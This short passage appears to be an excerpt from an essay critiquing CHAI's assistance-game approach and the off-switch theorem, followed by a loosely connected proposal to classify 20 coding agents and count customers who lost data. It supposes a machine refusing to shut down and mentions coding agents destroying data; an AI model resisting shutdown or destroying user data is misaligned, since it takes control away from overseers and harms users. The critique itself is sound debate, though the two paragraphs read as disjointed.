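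CHAI's theory has a subtler version of the problem. If a machine built on its principles refused to shut down, its designers could say that the machine's probabilities must have been wrong, as they are in Carey's example. They would be right, and the off-switch theorem would still hold. But the practical claim that building machines this way makes them safer can be shown to be false only if somebody can check a machine's uncertainty before it misbehaves.

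Supporters of any usage could settle the matter by classifying 20 coding agents now on sale as human-centred or not, publishing the list with their reasons, and counting a year later how many customers in each group had lost data.
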